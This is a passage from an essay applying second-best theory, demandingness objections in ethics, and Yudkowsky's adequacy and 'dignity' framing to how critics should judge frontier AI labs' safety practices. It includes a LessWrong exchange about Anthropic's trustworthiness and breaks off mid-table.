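A partial remedy is to make the lab write down its estimates in advance. In September 2026, two months after the break-in, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. The company wrote that these documents would ideally become "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power, but conceded that matching those industries' rigour would be difficult. If a lab had to state its P, its L and the cost of each precaution it rejected, outsiders could challenge the figures before the training run instead of after an accident.

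## Why copying part of an ideal lab can make things worse

The Hand formula weighs precautions one at a time. That works if each precaution does the same amount of good whatever else is going on, but some practices help only in combination with others. A lab that can't match the ideal lab in everything may therefore do harm by copying only some of its practices.

The *second best* is the best attainable outcome when at least one condition of the ideal cannot be met. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that reaching it may require departing from the ideal's other conditions, even when those can still be met.

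### Tea, coffee and filters

Their own example was about tariffs, and Lipsey (2007) summarises it in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*. A small country produces one good, say tea, and imports two others, say coffee and coffee filters. If nothing else distorts the economy, the ideal is to have no tariffs, but suppose a political deal fixes the coffee tariff at 20%.

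The coffee tariff makes people drink too much tea and too little coffee. A subsidy on filters makes coffee cheaper to drink and so undoes some of the damage. The best tariff on filters is therefore below zero, even though zero would be best if there were no tariff on coffee.

If the other import were teapots, the best tariff would be above 20%, because expensive teapots discourage people from drinking tea. If it were cocoa, which people drink instead of either tea or coffee, the best tariff would be between zero and 20%. In all of these cases, the government could choose a tariff of zero, but it would be the wrong choice.

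### The theorem

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the amounts of n different things, and let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the value to be maximised, like V in the earlier examples. (F no longer stands for a set of options.) The equation Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes the limits on what is possible, such as a fixed budget. Fᵢ is the rate at which F rises as xᵢ increases and everything else stays the same. Φᵢ is the corresponding rate for Φ, so it measures how much of the budget a little more xᵢ uses up.

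At the best point, an extra unit of budget must bring the same value wherever it goes. If λ is that value, then

Fᵢ = λΦᵢ for every i

Dividing this by the equation for xₙ removes λ:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every i

The left side is the rate at which a little xᵢ can replace xₙ without changing the total value, and the right side is the rate at which the budget allows the swap. Suppose another week of testing is worth as much to a lab as three audits but costs as much as two. The left side is then 3 and the right side is 2, so the lab should give up two audits and test for another week. It should keep swapping until the two sides are equal.

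Now suppose that something prevents the condition for x₁ from holding, so that

F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ, where k ≠ 1

The number k measures how far the balance between x₁ and xₙ is from the ideal one. There are now two constraints, so the solution needs two multipliers. β does the job that λ did, and μ measures how much value a slight loosening of the new constraint would bring. Changing any xᵢ may also change F₁/Fₙ − kΦ₁/Φₙ, which has to stay at zero, and Hᵢ is the rate at which it does so. The condition for the best point becomes

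Fᵢ = βΦᵢ + μHᵢ

and dividing by the equation for xₙ gives

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βΦᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βΦₙ + μHₙ)

This matches the original condition only if μ = 0 or HᵢΦₙ = HₙΦᵢ. If the new constraint binds, μ isn't zero. The other equation could hold by chance, but there is no general reason it should. So once one condition fails, it is usually best to break the others too, even those that could still be met. The extra term μHᵢ is there because xᵢ now also affects the part of the system that has gone wrong, as filters affect coffee drinking.

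An important exception arises when F and Φ are *separable*, meaning that each is a sum of terms that each depend on only one x. Then Hᵢ is zero for everything except x₁ and xₙ, and the original balance still holds between any two of the others. Lipsey knows of few real economies, if any, where anyone has demonstrated separability.

### Beyond economics

Nothing in the proof is specific to goods or prices. Wiens (2019) argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the result applies wherever people judge options by several criteria and have to trade one off against another. Political philosophers had mostly applied it to policies and institutions, but Wiens extends it to the principles behind them.

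In his example, the value of a society is its freedom times its equality times its security (f × e × s), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three conflict, and are limited by f + e²s² = 1. The best society scores about 0.67 on freedom and 0.76 on both equality and security.

Wiens then supposes that equality can't go above 0.6. The best response is to leave freedom at 0.67 and raise security to 0.96, well above its ideal level. A society that copied the ideal levels of freedom and security would have a value of about 0.3 instead of nearly 0.4. Similarly, if a lab can't test a model for as long as the ideal lab would, it may need to watch the model more closely after release than the ideal lab would.

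Wiens finds this adjustment unsurprising because the rule for balancing freedom against security doesn't change. He thinks the theorem's warning about unexpected departures applies only when an obstacle prevents the ideal balance between two criteria, not when it prevents the ideal level of one. He is right about the mathematics. But critics of labs mostly recommend levels, such as four months of testing, and copying the ideal level can be a mistake with either kind of obstacle.

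His example of an obstacle to a balance is less convincing. He fixes the balance between freedom and security at twice its ideal value, and concludes that the society shouldn't keep the ideal balance between freedom and equality "even if nothing prevents us from doing so". But in his model both ideal balances reduce to the same equation, f = 2e²s², so the society can't keep one without keeping the other. The general proof doesn't depend on this example, and the coffee filter example illustrates it better because the government could set that tariff to zero.

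### Two features of an ideal lab

Suppose an ideal lab has two features. It practises strict caution, releasing no model until it is satisfied that the model is safe, and it works under shared industry rules that require the same of its rivals. The safety scores are again invented.

| | Score | Score with whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 40 | 45 |
| Strict caution alone | 30 | 35 |
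| Shared rules alone | 60 | 65 |
| Both features | 100 | 105 |

Caution alone scores badly because customers move to careless rivals while the lab waits, and the lab loses its influence over the industry. Under shared rules the rivals have to wait too, so the lab doesn't lose customers or influence by waiting. Adding caution lowers the score by 10 without the rules and raises it by 40 with them. An adviser who told a real lab to be as cautious as the ideal lab, without checking for shared rules, would make things worse if there were none.

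The order of the reforms also matters. If the rules come first, the score rises from 40 to 60 and then to 100. If caution comes first, the score has to fall to 30 before it can reach 100. That may still be worth it if the lab's example helps to bring about the rules. Let p be the chance that it does, and suppose the rules won't come otherwise. Caution is then the better bet when

30(1 − p) + 100p > 40

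which means that p has to be above 1/7, or about 14%. This is the kind of path that Simmons had in mind with his mountains, and a defender of early caution should be able to say why the chance is that high.

Protection for whistleblowers adds 5 points in every row, so the scale now has to go past 100. Its value doesn't depend on the rules or the lab's caution, so an adviser can recommend it without knowing whether the rules exist or whether the lab is cautious.

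This table isn't strictly an example of the theorem. Hammerton and Patra point out in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* that Lipsey and Lancaster's proof needs quantities that vary smoothly, whereas a lab in the table either has a feature or lacks it. Wiens explains that the theorem is interesting because it covers cases where small changes have only small effects, which is where copying most of an ideal seems safest.

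### The fallacy of approximation

The broader mistake, which Estlund calls the *fallacy of approximation*, is to assume that because a whole set of conditions is valuable, meeting more of them must be better than meeting fewer. Hammerton and Patra adapt an example of his in which a doctor prescribes one pill for a dangerous heart condition and another for the first pill's debilitating side effects. If one pill is out of stock, taking only the other may be a bad idea, even though it is closer to the prescription than taking neither.

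People can also go wrong by dropping something because the ideal lacks it. In the article *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) suggests that a society of very impartial people might do without some schemes for compensating victims of injustice, since these schemes can encourage selfish thinking. Abolishing them among people who are far from impartial might be a disaster. Similarly, an ideal lab might need no rule against its chief executive overruling the safety team, because the chief executive would never want to do so without a good reason. A real lab that dropped the rule would be more like the ideal lab but also more dangerous.

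Hammerton and Patra think Estlund's account is too narrow because it covers only which conditions someone meets, and many conditions can be met to different degrees. They imagine a government that adds $1,000 to a person's retirement fund if the person puts in at least $1,000. Someone who puts in $900 gets nothing from the government. A lab could make the same mistake by running three weeks of a test that gives no usable result until the fourth week.

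They also object to calling all such reasoning fallacious. Someone with a sprained ankle and dry eyes who can get only the eye drops should still use them, because the two treatments work independently. People often don't know how the features of a good example work together. In that case, judging an option by how closely it resembles the example can be a sensible rule of thumb, as long as they treat the conclusion as likely rather than certain. A small lab that copies a careful lab's testing procedures without fully understanding them is probably doing the right thing.

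How well the rule of thumb works depends on how people describe the ideal. Schwarz argues in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that getting as close as possible to the ideal is plausibly best if everything in the description is good in itself and more of it is always better. Critics' lists of demands on labs mostly consist of practices, such as longer tests or smaller contracts, that are valuable for their effects. A lab could adopt nearly all of them and still be far from the safety they are meant to produce.

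### Demands that depend on other conditions

The value of almost any demand on a lab depends on the situation. But an adviser can recommend a practice knowing only that it does some good whatever rivals and governments do. The demands to worry about are those that help in some situations and do harm in others.

Publishing research can make things worse when the research also helps people build more powerful models, as the work on scaling laws by Anthropic's future founders did. If every developer had good safeguards, open publication would let them all learn faster at little risk. Without those safeguards, it also helps careless developers. A paper on detecting deception in models is much less of a problem, so critics should say which research they want a lab to publish.

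Whether a lab does good by refusing revenue depends on where the customers go instead and how the lab would have spent the money. If they go to a company with weaker safeguards, the refusal may leave the public less safe. The loss is greater if the lab would have spent the money on safety research that nobody else will fund. But refusing could be a clear improvement if the money would have gone to a larger model that pushed rivals to hurry. A lab funded by donations can also refuse business far more easily than one that needs revenue to pay for computing.

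Staying behind the frontier helps if rivals are chasing the lab, because they lose a reason to rush when it slows down. It helps much less if several companies are level, because the others will keep racing one another. A lab that stays behind also loses influence, and perhaps the ability to study the most dangerous models. The LessWrong commenter who wanted Anthropic to stay slightly behind and Amodei, who wants it at the frontier, disagree about which of these situations the company is in, and describing an ideal lab can't settle that disagreement.

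Honesty is different because when a lab tells a government that its model is safer than it is, the government decides on worse information, whether or not the lab's rivals are honest. Rivals still affect what a lab loses by being honest, since it may lose investors to one that exaggerates. That loss would have to be very large to outweigh the harm of misleading the people who make the rules, who can't set good shared rules if labs mislead them. Frank talk about what a model can do might also speed up the race, but a lab can avoid much of that danger by keeping a technique secret without lying about it.

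Like honesty, disclosing incidents is useful even if rivals don't do it, though the case for it is a little weaker. When Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected its hacking tests to the internet, every other developer could check its own tests for the same fault. Disclosure can do harm if it gives attackers instructions, but a lab can withhold the technical details until it has fixed the problem. A harder problem is that a lab that reports its accidents looks worse than one that hides them, so disclosure could in principle backfire by driving customers to secretive companies. A law requiring every lab to report would remove this problem, but the reports are probably worth having without one, because other labs can act on them at once and customers rarely switch over a single accident.

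A demand that depends on other conditions may still be good, but the critic has to recommend those conditions too. For example, a critic who asks a lab to stay behind the frontier also has to explain how the lab would pay its safety researchers.

### Showing the interaction

A lab could easily misuse this argument to reject every demand for a safety practice, since the world isn't ideal and almost any practice might do harm in the wrong circumstances. The theorem doesn't justify that, because Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that meeting one more condition of the ideal may make things worse. Their proof doesn't show which practices, if any, are harmful at a particular lab.

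The second-best theorem identifies what people need to find out, which is how a practice interacts with the conditions that are missing. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay hostile to the theory, therefore goes too far when it dismisses it as something for blackboard demonstrations that can't help with public issues. Wiens (2016), in *Assessing ideal theories*, similarly concludes that the theorem doesn't refute the general view that reformers should aim for an ideal, but does require them to study causes.

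Lipsey answers the complaint that his theorem can justify "just about any crazy interventionist policy" partly by pointing out that people abuse the ideal too. For instance, they tell a poor country to end its sugar subsidies when subsidised American sugar will then wipe out its industry and leave the workers unemployed. More convincingly, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to depart from competitive markets, because he thinks they are the best known way to allocate resources. Similarly, a lab that departs from good safety practice should have to name the missing condition, explain how the practice does harm without that condition, and give some evidence that the harm is greater than the benefit.

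The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave another reason to stick to the ideal when nobody knows which way to depart from it. Suppose an ideal lab would test for four months, and a real lab suspects that three or five would suit it better but can't tell which. If the damage is the square of the error in months, staying at four causes damage of 1 either way. Switching to five causes no damage if five is right and damage of 4 if three is right, an average of 2, so the lab should stay at four.

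Lipsey objects that this depends on damage growing faster and faster as the error grows, which isn't always true. If the damage were the square root of the error, staying would still do 1 unit of damage, but switching would do only about 0.7 on average. Ng's argument is strongest where large mistakes are much worse than small ones. That is plausible for testing a dangerous model, so a lab that only suspects it should test for less time has a poor case for shortening its tests.

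This kind of argument underlies the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when a rival does, as well as the usual case against a unilateral pause. OpenAI's clause requires it to make a judgement about overall risk. If it published that judgement and the evidence for it, outsiders could check whether the interaction is real.

Critics can misuse the theorem too. A safety-motivated lab copies part of an ideal, since it does safety research but still races to build stronger models. The LessWrong commenter who worried about false confidence in Anthropic described an interaction that could make the company worse than an openly careless one. This is a serious possibility, but the commenter offered no evidence that it had happened. Such evidence could include legislators who voted against a safety law and cited the voluntary policies of companies like Anthropic as their reason.

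## Whether critics ask too much

A lab can admit that it had a safer option that would have done some good, but still deny that it was obliged to choose it. This is the *demandingness objection*, that a standard requires more of an agent than morality can. Few people, for example, blame a neighbour for not being a hero. The lab in the worked example scores 45 and could have scored 70. If the objection works, the lab was free to forgo at least some of those 25 points.

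### What one person owes a stranger

Much of the debate about demandingness started with Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Singer argues that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer thinks distance makes no moral difference, so the same person should also give to famine relief, perhaps until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it prevented. He also offers a weaker principle, which applies only to very bad things that people can prevent without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even this principle would rule out buying new clothes just to look well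 dressed.

Many people find this too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that if everyone must always do the most good they can, it is wrong to spend an evening watching television when the food bank needs volunteers. Samuel Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, a book first published in 1982, defends a permission to favour one's own projects up to a limit. Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, a review from 1984, reconstructs the idea as a formula. A person may refuse a sacrifice when

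loss to others ≤ M × cost to the person

M is the extra weight that people may give to their own interests. If M is 10, someone may refuse to give up $100 to spare strangers a loss of $1,000, but must give it up to spare them a loss of $2,000.

Kagan doubts that anyone has justified this permission. Scheffler defends it by arguing that people naturally care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and that morality should take account of this. Kagan answers that the way people tend to behave doesn't show that they are allowed to behave that way. He finds two other philosophers' defences no better, and ends by suggesting that the intuition that morality can't require so much may be mistaken.

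His other objection matters more for AI labs. Most people think nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M has to be large enough to permit a refusal. But the same M would permit someone to kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the formula compares the sizes of the losses without regard to who causes them. The obvious repair is to let people favour themselves when deciding whether to help but not when deciding whether to do harm, though Scheffler had rejected rules of that kind.

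A lab that releases a dangerous model exposes other people to a risk it created, which is closer to killing the uncle than to walking past the pond. Duties not to harm can be extremely demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who can survive only by killing an innocent person has to accept death. So a lab can't escape its duty not to endanger the public just by showing that the duty is demanding. The Hand formula for negligence also gives no extra weight to the lab's own burdens, which amounts to setting M at 1. It still excuses the lab from precautions whose burden exceeds the harm they prevent. Some such limit is sensible, since everyone who drives a car puts other people at a little risk.

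The permission to favour oneself is more plausible when critics ask a lab to help, for example by funding outside researchers or lobbying for a good law. Even then, people's sense of what is reasonable is a poor guide. Singer remarks that a proposal to give away half of one's income will sound absurd where giving 5% counts as very generous. If most labs used 2% of their computing power for safety research, a call for 20% would probably sound absurd too, even if they could easily spare it.

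### Whether a company has a life to protect

The usual reasons for letting people favour themselves fit companies badly. Scheffler's reason is about how individuals care for their own projects. Another is that people's bodies and time would not really belong to them if people were morally required to give them up whenever somebody else would benefit slightly more, but a company has no body or personal time.

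A lab's staff, investors and customers are people with lives of their own, and demands on the lab can harm them. But their losses should count the same as anyone else's unless there is a reason to give them extra weight. Suppose a delay would cost everyone connected with a lab $30 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm to the public. The lab should then delay, unless it can justify giving its side's losses at least about 1.7 times as much weight as the public's.

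Investors have a weak claim to extra weight for their losses. They bought shares knowing they might lose money, and the permission covers only losses to the agent or, at most, to people close to the agent. Customers' claim is also weak, since they can often use another product for a few months. Staff have a better claim, especially if they would lose their jobs. But some philosophers think the extra weight should grow with the size of the loss, so that a person may refuse to suffer a headache only if others would lose less than five times as much, but may refuse to lose their legs even if others would lose twenty times as much. A fall in the value of a well-paid engineer's shares is closer to the headache, so on this view it would get less extra weight.

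Unlike a person, a company can also spread a burden among several people. Writing public comments exhausts Hatfield-Dodds at Anthropic, for example, but the company can pay others to write them.

The hardest demand for a company to meet is one that might force it to close. Closure would hurt its staff and investors, but a safety-motivated lab can't value its own survival apart from what it does for safety. If the world would be less safe without the lab, V already includes that loss, so treating closure as a further sacrifice would count the loss twice.

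### When rivals don't do their share

Liam Murphy has little sympathy for the general complaint about excessive demands, which he thinks does little more than affirm the status quo. He objects instead to having to do more because other people do less. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes him: "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share." His *compliance condition* holds that a principle of beneficence (a duty to help others) should never require more of someone than it would if everybody complied.

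Singer had already considered a version of this. If everyone in Britain as well off as he was gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so it may seem that nobody has to give more. He replied that the conclusion holds only if everyone does give £5. Since they won't, anyone who gives more will prevent more suffering.

Keith Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests Murphy's view with two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. Each should save one, which would take only a small sacrifice. John refuses, and Murphy accepts that Jane then has no duty to save the second child. Horton finds this very hard to believe. He thinks unfairness is a real objection whose strength varies, from weak when the extra sacrifice is small to possibly decisive when it is large.

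Horton also disagrees with Murphy about whether it is unfair, in the ordinary sense, to make people do more than their share. Murphy says it isn't, because the principle treats everyone alike. Horton imagines a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands a second month. The warden would still be unfair if he did this to every prisoner.

Suppose four labs should each pay $25 million for shared safety research, and two refuse. On Murphy's view, the other two still owe only $25 million each, so half of the work goes undone. On Horton's view, whether they owe more depends on how much of a burden the extra payment would be. For companies that spend billions on computing power, another $25 million is a small burden, so they should probably pay it if the research is important.

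A lab with careless rivals could make a more ambitious argument from Murphy. If every developer tested its models for four months, no lab would lose customers by doing so. Because its rivals don't, a careful lab does lose customers, so their failings make its duty more demanding. This extra burden is real and unfair. But Murphy's condition limits duties to help, and testing a dangerous product before selling it is part of a duty not to harm. A haulage firm whose competitors skip their brake checks will lose business by doing its own, but it still has to do them. The lab's grievance against its rivals gives it an excellent reason to lobby for a law that binds every developer, but a much weaker reason to pass the risk on to the public.

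### Taking on a dangerous role

Nobody has to become a doctor, but people who do owe their patients a good deal more than a stranger does. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, ordinary morality does not oblige a doctor to risk her life in an epidemic without protective drugs and equipment.

Anthropic's founders chose their role too, and every frontier lab has chosen to do something dangerous, whatever it has promised. But Anthropic attracted money and staff partly by presenting itself as the careful one, so people who relied on that description can fairly expect more from it than from a company that never offered it.

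Someone who takes on a role and can't afford to do it properly should also usually stop rather than do it badly. A surgeon without the money for sterile instruments should stop operating, unless the patient will die without an operation and nobody better is available. A lab that appeals to the race to the top is claiming a similar exception, that the world would be in more danger without a careful company at the frontier. The lab may be right, but it has to show that its work makes the world safer, and its expenses are no evidence of that.

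Bernard Williams, an early critic of demanding moral theories, described a chemist called George who objects to chemical and biological weapons. George can take a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will get it. Williams thought it absurd to say that George must take the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that George presumably thinks taking it would be wrong, so the case is about more than his sacrifice.

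Anthropic resembles a George who took the job willingly. His reason for taking it limits how he may do it. If he took it to slow the work down but works as fast as the zealous chemist would have, he has lost his justification, even if his colleagues would have disliked him slowing down. Anthropic's stated reason is to set an example rather than to slow the work, so the equivalent failure would be to stop setting one.

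Employees have also chosen their role. One LessWrong commenter argued that people who give their working lives to a company have a strong duty, though not an absolute one, to find out whether it is doing serious harm. Another replied that deciding how much of that risk to accept is complicated, and that he had once joined a secret project at MIRI knowing it might damage his judgement. The demandingness objection has more force for employees, whose careers and homes may depend on their jobs. It is a better defence for an employee who hesitates to resign than for one who never looks into the question, since looking into it might take a few evenings.

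### Saving one child when saving two costs no more

Defenders sometimes suggest that since a lab didn't have to prioritise safety at all, any safety work it does is a bonus and critics should be grateful. A puzzle by the philosopher Joe Horton shows what is wrong with this inference. In the version Pummer (2019) gives in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms.

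It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing both arms is a terrible sacrifice. It seems wrong to save only one child, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Together, these judgments seem to imply that you ought to save neither child rather than only one. That is hard to accept, since it discourages a rescue. Joe Horton called this the *all or nothing problem*.

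His solution is that people may do nothing only if they are unwilling to make the sacrifice. People who are willing to lose their arms for one child cannot cite that loss as a reason for leaving the other, so they ought to save both. If they won't save both, they ought at least to save one.

Pummer sees two difficulties with this view. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others ever goes beyond duty, because being willing to make the sacrifice makes it a duty. It also seems to require less of mean people. Suppose two people each refuse to sacrifice their arms to help others, one after agonising over it and one without a second thought. On this view, the first acted wrongly because they were willing at some level, while the second did nothing wrong.

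Pummer prefers to reject the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". He makes the step look absurd by changing the numbers. Suppose pressing one button would save a hundred children but drop you into burning coals, and pressing another would do the same and also save another child's foot. It would be wrong to press the first button rather than the second, but it doesn't follow that someone who won't save the foot must let the hundred children die. He argues that someone who isn't going to do the best thing has a *conditional permission* to do the next best.

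So the defence's conclusion doesn't follow. Even if a lab had been free to do no safety work, it could still act wrongly by doing some when doing more would require no extra sacrifice. Suppose a lab has paid a team to find out how its hacking tests can go wrong. Sending the findings to other developers would take almost no extra effort, and withholding them would be like saving one child and leaving the second. The argument doesn't extend to another four months of testing, which would require much more. Critics who use it have to show that the extra step would require almost no further sacrifice.

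Pummer's answer also limits what critics can conclude. The fact that a lab won't share its findings doesn't mean it should disband the team that produced them. A critic can say the lab acted wrongly and still prefer it to a lab that never did the research.

However, the comparison with a rescuer makes the lab look better than it should in several ways. A rescuer who stays away leaves the children in the danger they were already in. A company that builds frontier models and ignores safety adds to the danger, so its equivalent of staying away is to build no such models. The founders were free to make that choice, but neither they nor their rivals ever had the right to build the models carelessly.

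The permission to do nothing also depends on the size of the sacrifice. Pummer thinks that if the rescue required no sacrifice, you plausibly ought to save both children. Founding a frontier lab has made people rich, so it isn't comparable to losing one's arms, although particular safety measures do cost the company money. Also, saving one child doesn't harm the other, whereas partial safety work might do harm if it gives legislators false confidence. The lab's fault would then be worse than failing to finish a good deed.

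### Too costly, impossible or perfectionist

People who say that critics ask too much can mean different things, and a reply to one complaint often misses the others.

| Complaint | What it claims | How a critic can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No option open to the lab would meet the demand | Point to a lab that meets it, or ask what would happen if the leaders ordered it |
| Too costly | The lab could meet the demand but would lose more than it owes | Compare the loss with the harm prevented, and ask who bears each |
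| Perfectionist | The critic condemns everything short of the best | Say what lesser result would be acceptable |

A critic might demand that a lab test every new model for four months. The objection that this is impossible is usually false, for the reasons Estlund gave about people who can do something but won't. The objection that it is too costly may be true. Calling the critic a perfectionist would be fair if they would be just as angry about three months of testing as about none. A critic who would happily accept three months can answer the charge of perfectionism by saying so, but still has to address the cost.

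Lowering a moral standard doesn't necessarily make it easy to meet, and it can permit people to skip improvements that require no sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows both problems with *satisficing*, the view that people need only do enough good, for example two-thirds of the most they could do. That rule could oblige someone to die to save four people out of a possible six. It could also let someone press the less beneficial of two buttons when pressing the better one would be no harder, which seems wrong. Likewise, a lab that has done "enough" has no excuse for refusing a further improvement that requires no sacrifice.

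### Asking critics for a standard

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin published a long post on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He cited the early assurances about the frontier, the company's lobbying and its changes to the RSP. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the post contained evidence worth collecting but that its conclusion was "extremely low-resolution". Good criticism, he wrote, identifies a standard of behaviour and compares people or organisations with it. He wanted to know whether Anthropic was untrustworthy compared with other AI labs, with companies in general, or with people in general. (Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.)

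How trustworthy a lab seems depends a great deal on whom it is compared with. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Anthropic keeps 80% of its promises, other labs keep 50% and auditing firms keep 99%. Anthropic would then be much more trustworthy than its rivals and much less trustworthy than an auditor. Simply calling it "untrustworthy" would convey neither comparison.

Samin answered that a blunt conclusion can still be true, and asked Ngo to name any claim that was unfair. Ngo picked the claim that Anthropic is as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. He said both companies sell products but might differ widely in how much staff, computing power and executive time they devote to selling them, and he couldn't tell whether Samin knew about any of this. Samin also complained that Ngo's comment didn't meet his own standard. Ngo partly agreed, but said he holds prominent posts with strong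 headlines to a higher standard than comments.

Others in the discussion supplied the standards Ngo had asked for. One measured Anthropic against its own explicit statements, and asked whether anyone should expect it to keep a commitment when it has a strong incentive not to. Another proposed predictability. He said some people are trustworthy in the sense that their statements make it easy to guess what they will do, and he didn't think this was true of Anthropic. A third wanted readers to treat Anthropic like any other company and not take its leaders' statements at face value.

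An OpenAI employee said that many critiques of both companies rest on unrealistic and naive views of the world. In the most useful reply, a commenter pointed to financial auditing and some safety-critical industries, where a firm that loses its reputation for honesty can quickly go bankrupt. Real companies already meet that standard of honesty, so it is possible. The commenter conceded that AI companies face no such pressure and that changing this might be infeasible. The comparison answers the charge of naivety, but it is a better argument for changing the industry's incentives than for blaming one lab.

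Hatfield-Dodds also replied that he saw no use in discussing what an ideal civilisation would do about AI, and that most people he talks to think things would be worse if Anthropic didn't exist. Samin answered that his post was about honesty. He was right that this is a separate question, because a company can be good for the world and still mislead people.

Another commenter suspected that the two sides really disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, since a high chance would rule out compromises that look sensible if the chance is low. This explains a lot of the disagreement about how fast a lab should move, but much less of the disagreement about whether a particular statement was true.

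Ngo's request is fair, and Samin's post would have been stronger if it had met that request throughout. But Ngo went too far in advising readers to treat the post roughly as a list of links, because several of its charges compare what Anthropic said with what it later did, which is a clear enough standard. Readers could check those charges one at a time. When a reader pointed out that a supposed quotation from an Anthropic employee was somebody else's recollection of a conversation, Samin removed it and apologised.

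Ngo acknowledged that his standard makes criticism more work, so it is possible to ask too much of critics as well. Given some time, an outsider can name a standard and collect the public evidence. The outsider can't find out how Anthropic's executives divide their week, but the company can publish the figures if it thinks a comparison with OpenAI is unfair.

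## Adequacy thresholds and marginal improvement

Critics who name a standard can still disagree about how to judge a lab that falls below it. Tyre uses an *adequacy standard*, a fixed level of safety performance below which improvements count for little, and gives no partial credit. Under a *marginal standard*, every reduction in risk counts, even if the result is far from adequate.

Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of strict thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks every bit of improvement helps. They disagree largely about how likely humanity is to survive advanced AI, and only partly about how to judge labs.

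### Why known improvements go unmade

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asks when an outsider should expect to know better than the experts. The main example in the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is the Bank of Japan, which he thinks created too little money and cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. Several economists had spotted the mistake, but only the Bank could correct it, and its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. Investors couldn't profit from knowing better, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. In the stock market, by contrast, anyone who spots a serious pricing error can make a fortune by correcting it, so obvious errors don't last.

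The Bank later changed course under new leadership, and real growth of 2.3% followed. Yudkowsky admits he cherry-picked the example, and one spell of growth is weak evidence about its cause. But he explains well how such a mistake could last.

Later in the book, Yudkowsky gives a grimmer example, babies who have to be fed through a vein. For decades, the fat in their formula came from soybean oil. In a trial he cites, 37% of the babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9% of those on fish oil. Yet for years only one American hospital could supply a better formula, and the hospital couldn't legally sell it across state lines.

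Yudkowsky calls part of a society *adequate* at saving lives at a given price, such as 10,000 lives for $100,000, if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to do so. One altruist can sometimes repair an inadequate system, but usually not if it has two faults. In his simplified model of academia, researchers want citations and funders want prestige. If a project would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige, an altruistic researcher can't find a funder for it and an altruistic funder can't find a researcher.

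AI safety has the same problem. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $20 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, of which only $5 million would fall on the lab. An ordinary company would lose $15 million by adopting it. A safety-motivated lab is supposed to adopt it anyway, out of altruism. But if its investors would then move their money to a rival, the system has a second problem, and the lab's good intentions may not be enough.

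Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism can invent an argument that almost anything is inadequate. A critic who makes such an argument about a lab still has to name the improvement the lab failed to make.

His *Six Dimensions* uses "adequate" in a different sense, to describe a project good enough to build AGI without disaster. The lab in the worked example could take every opportunity open to it, reach 70, and still fail if avoiding disaster requires 80.

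### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, but most of its argument was serious. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, and that doubling humanity's chance of survival would still leave that chance at about 0%.

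That makes it hard to stay motivated, so he proposed measuring effort by how much it raises the log-odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. He counts dignity in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 33% to 50%.

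Most of his examples describe efforts that fail. He thinks humanity would die with more dignity if researchers warned a lab's managers about a dangerous model and the managers went ahead anyway than if nobody had checked the model for danger. Such work also leaves people better placed if the problem turns out to be easier than he expects.

He doesn't think desperation justifies lies or wild schemes. People who assume their plan will work, because everyone is doomed otherwise, tend to make several such assumptions. If they make three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of being real.

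Yudkowsky proposed both the strictest adequacy standard and a purely marginal one. A project that fails on all six of his adequacy dimensions can still earn what he calls dignity by improving humanity's log-odds of survival. The two standards are compatible because the first measures whether a project is safe enough, and the second measures whether an effort was worth making.

### One step at two points on the curve

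Let x be the log-odds of survival, using natural logarithms. The chance of survival is then

p = 1/(1 + e^−x)

This is the logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The table shows the same improvement in two places.

| Step in x | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in chance | Gain in log-odds | Reaches 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
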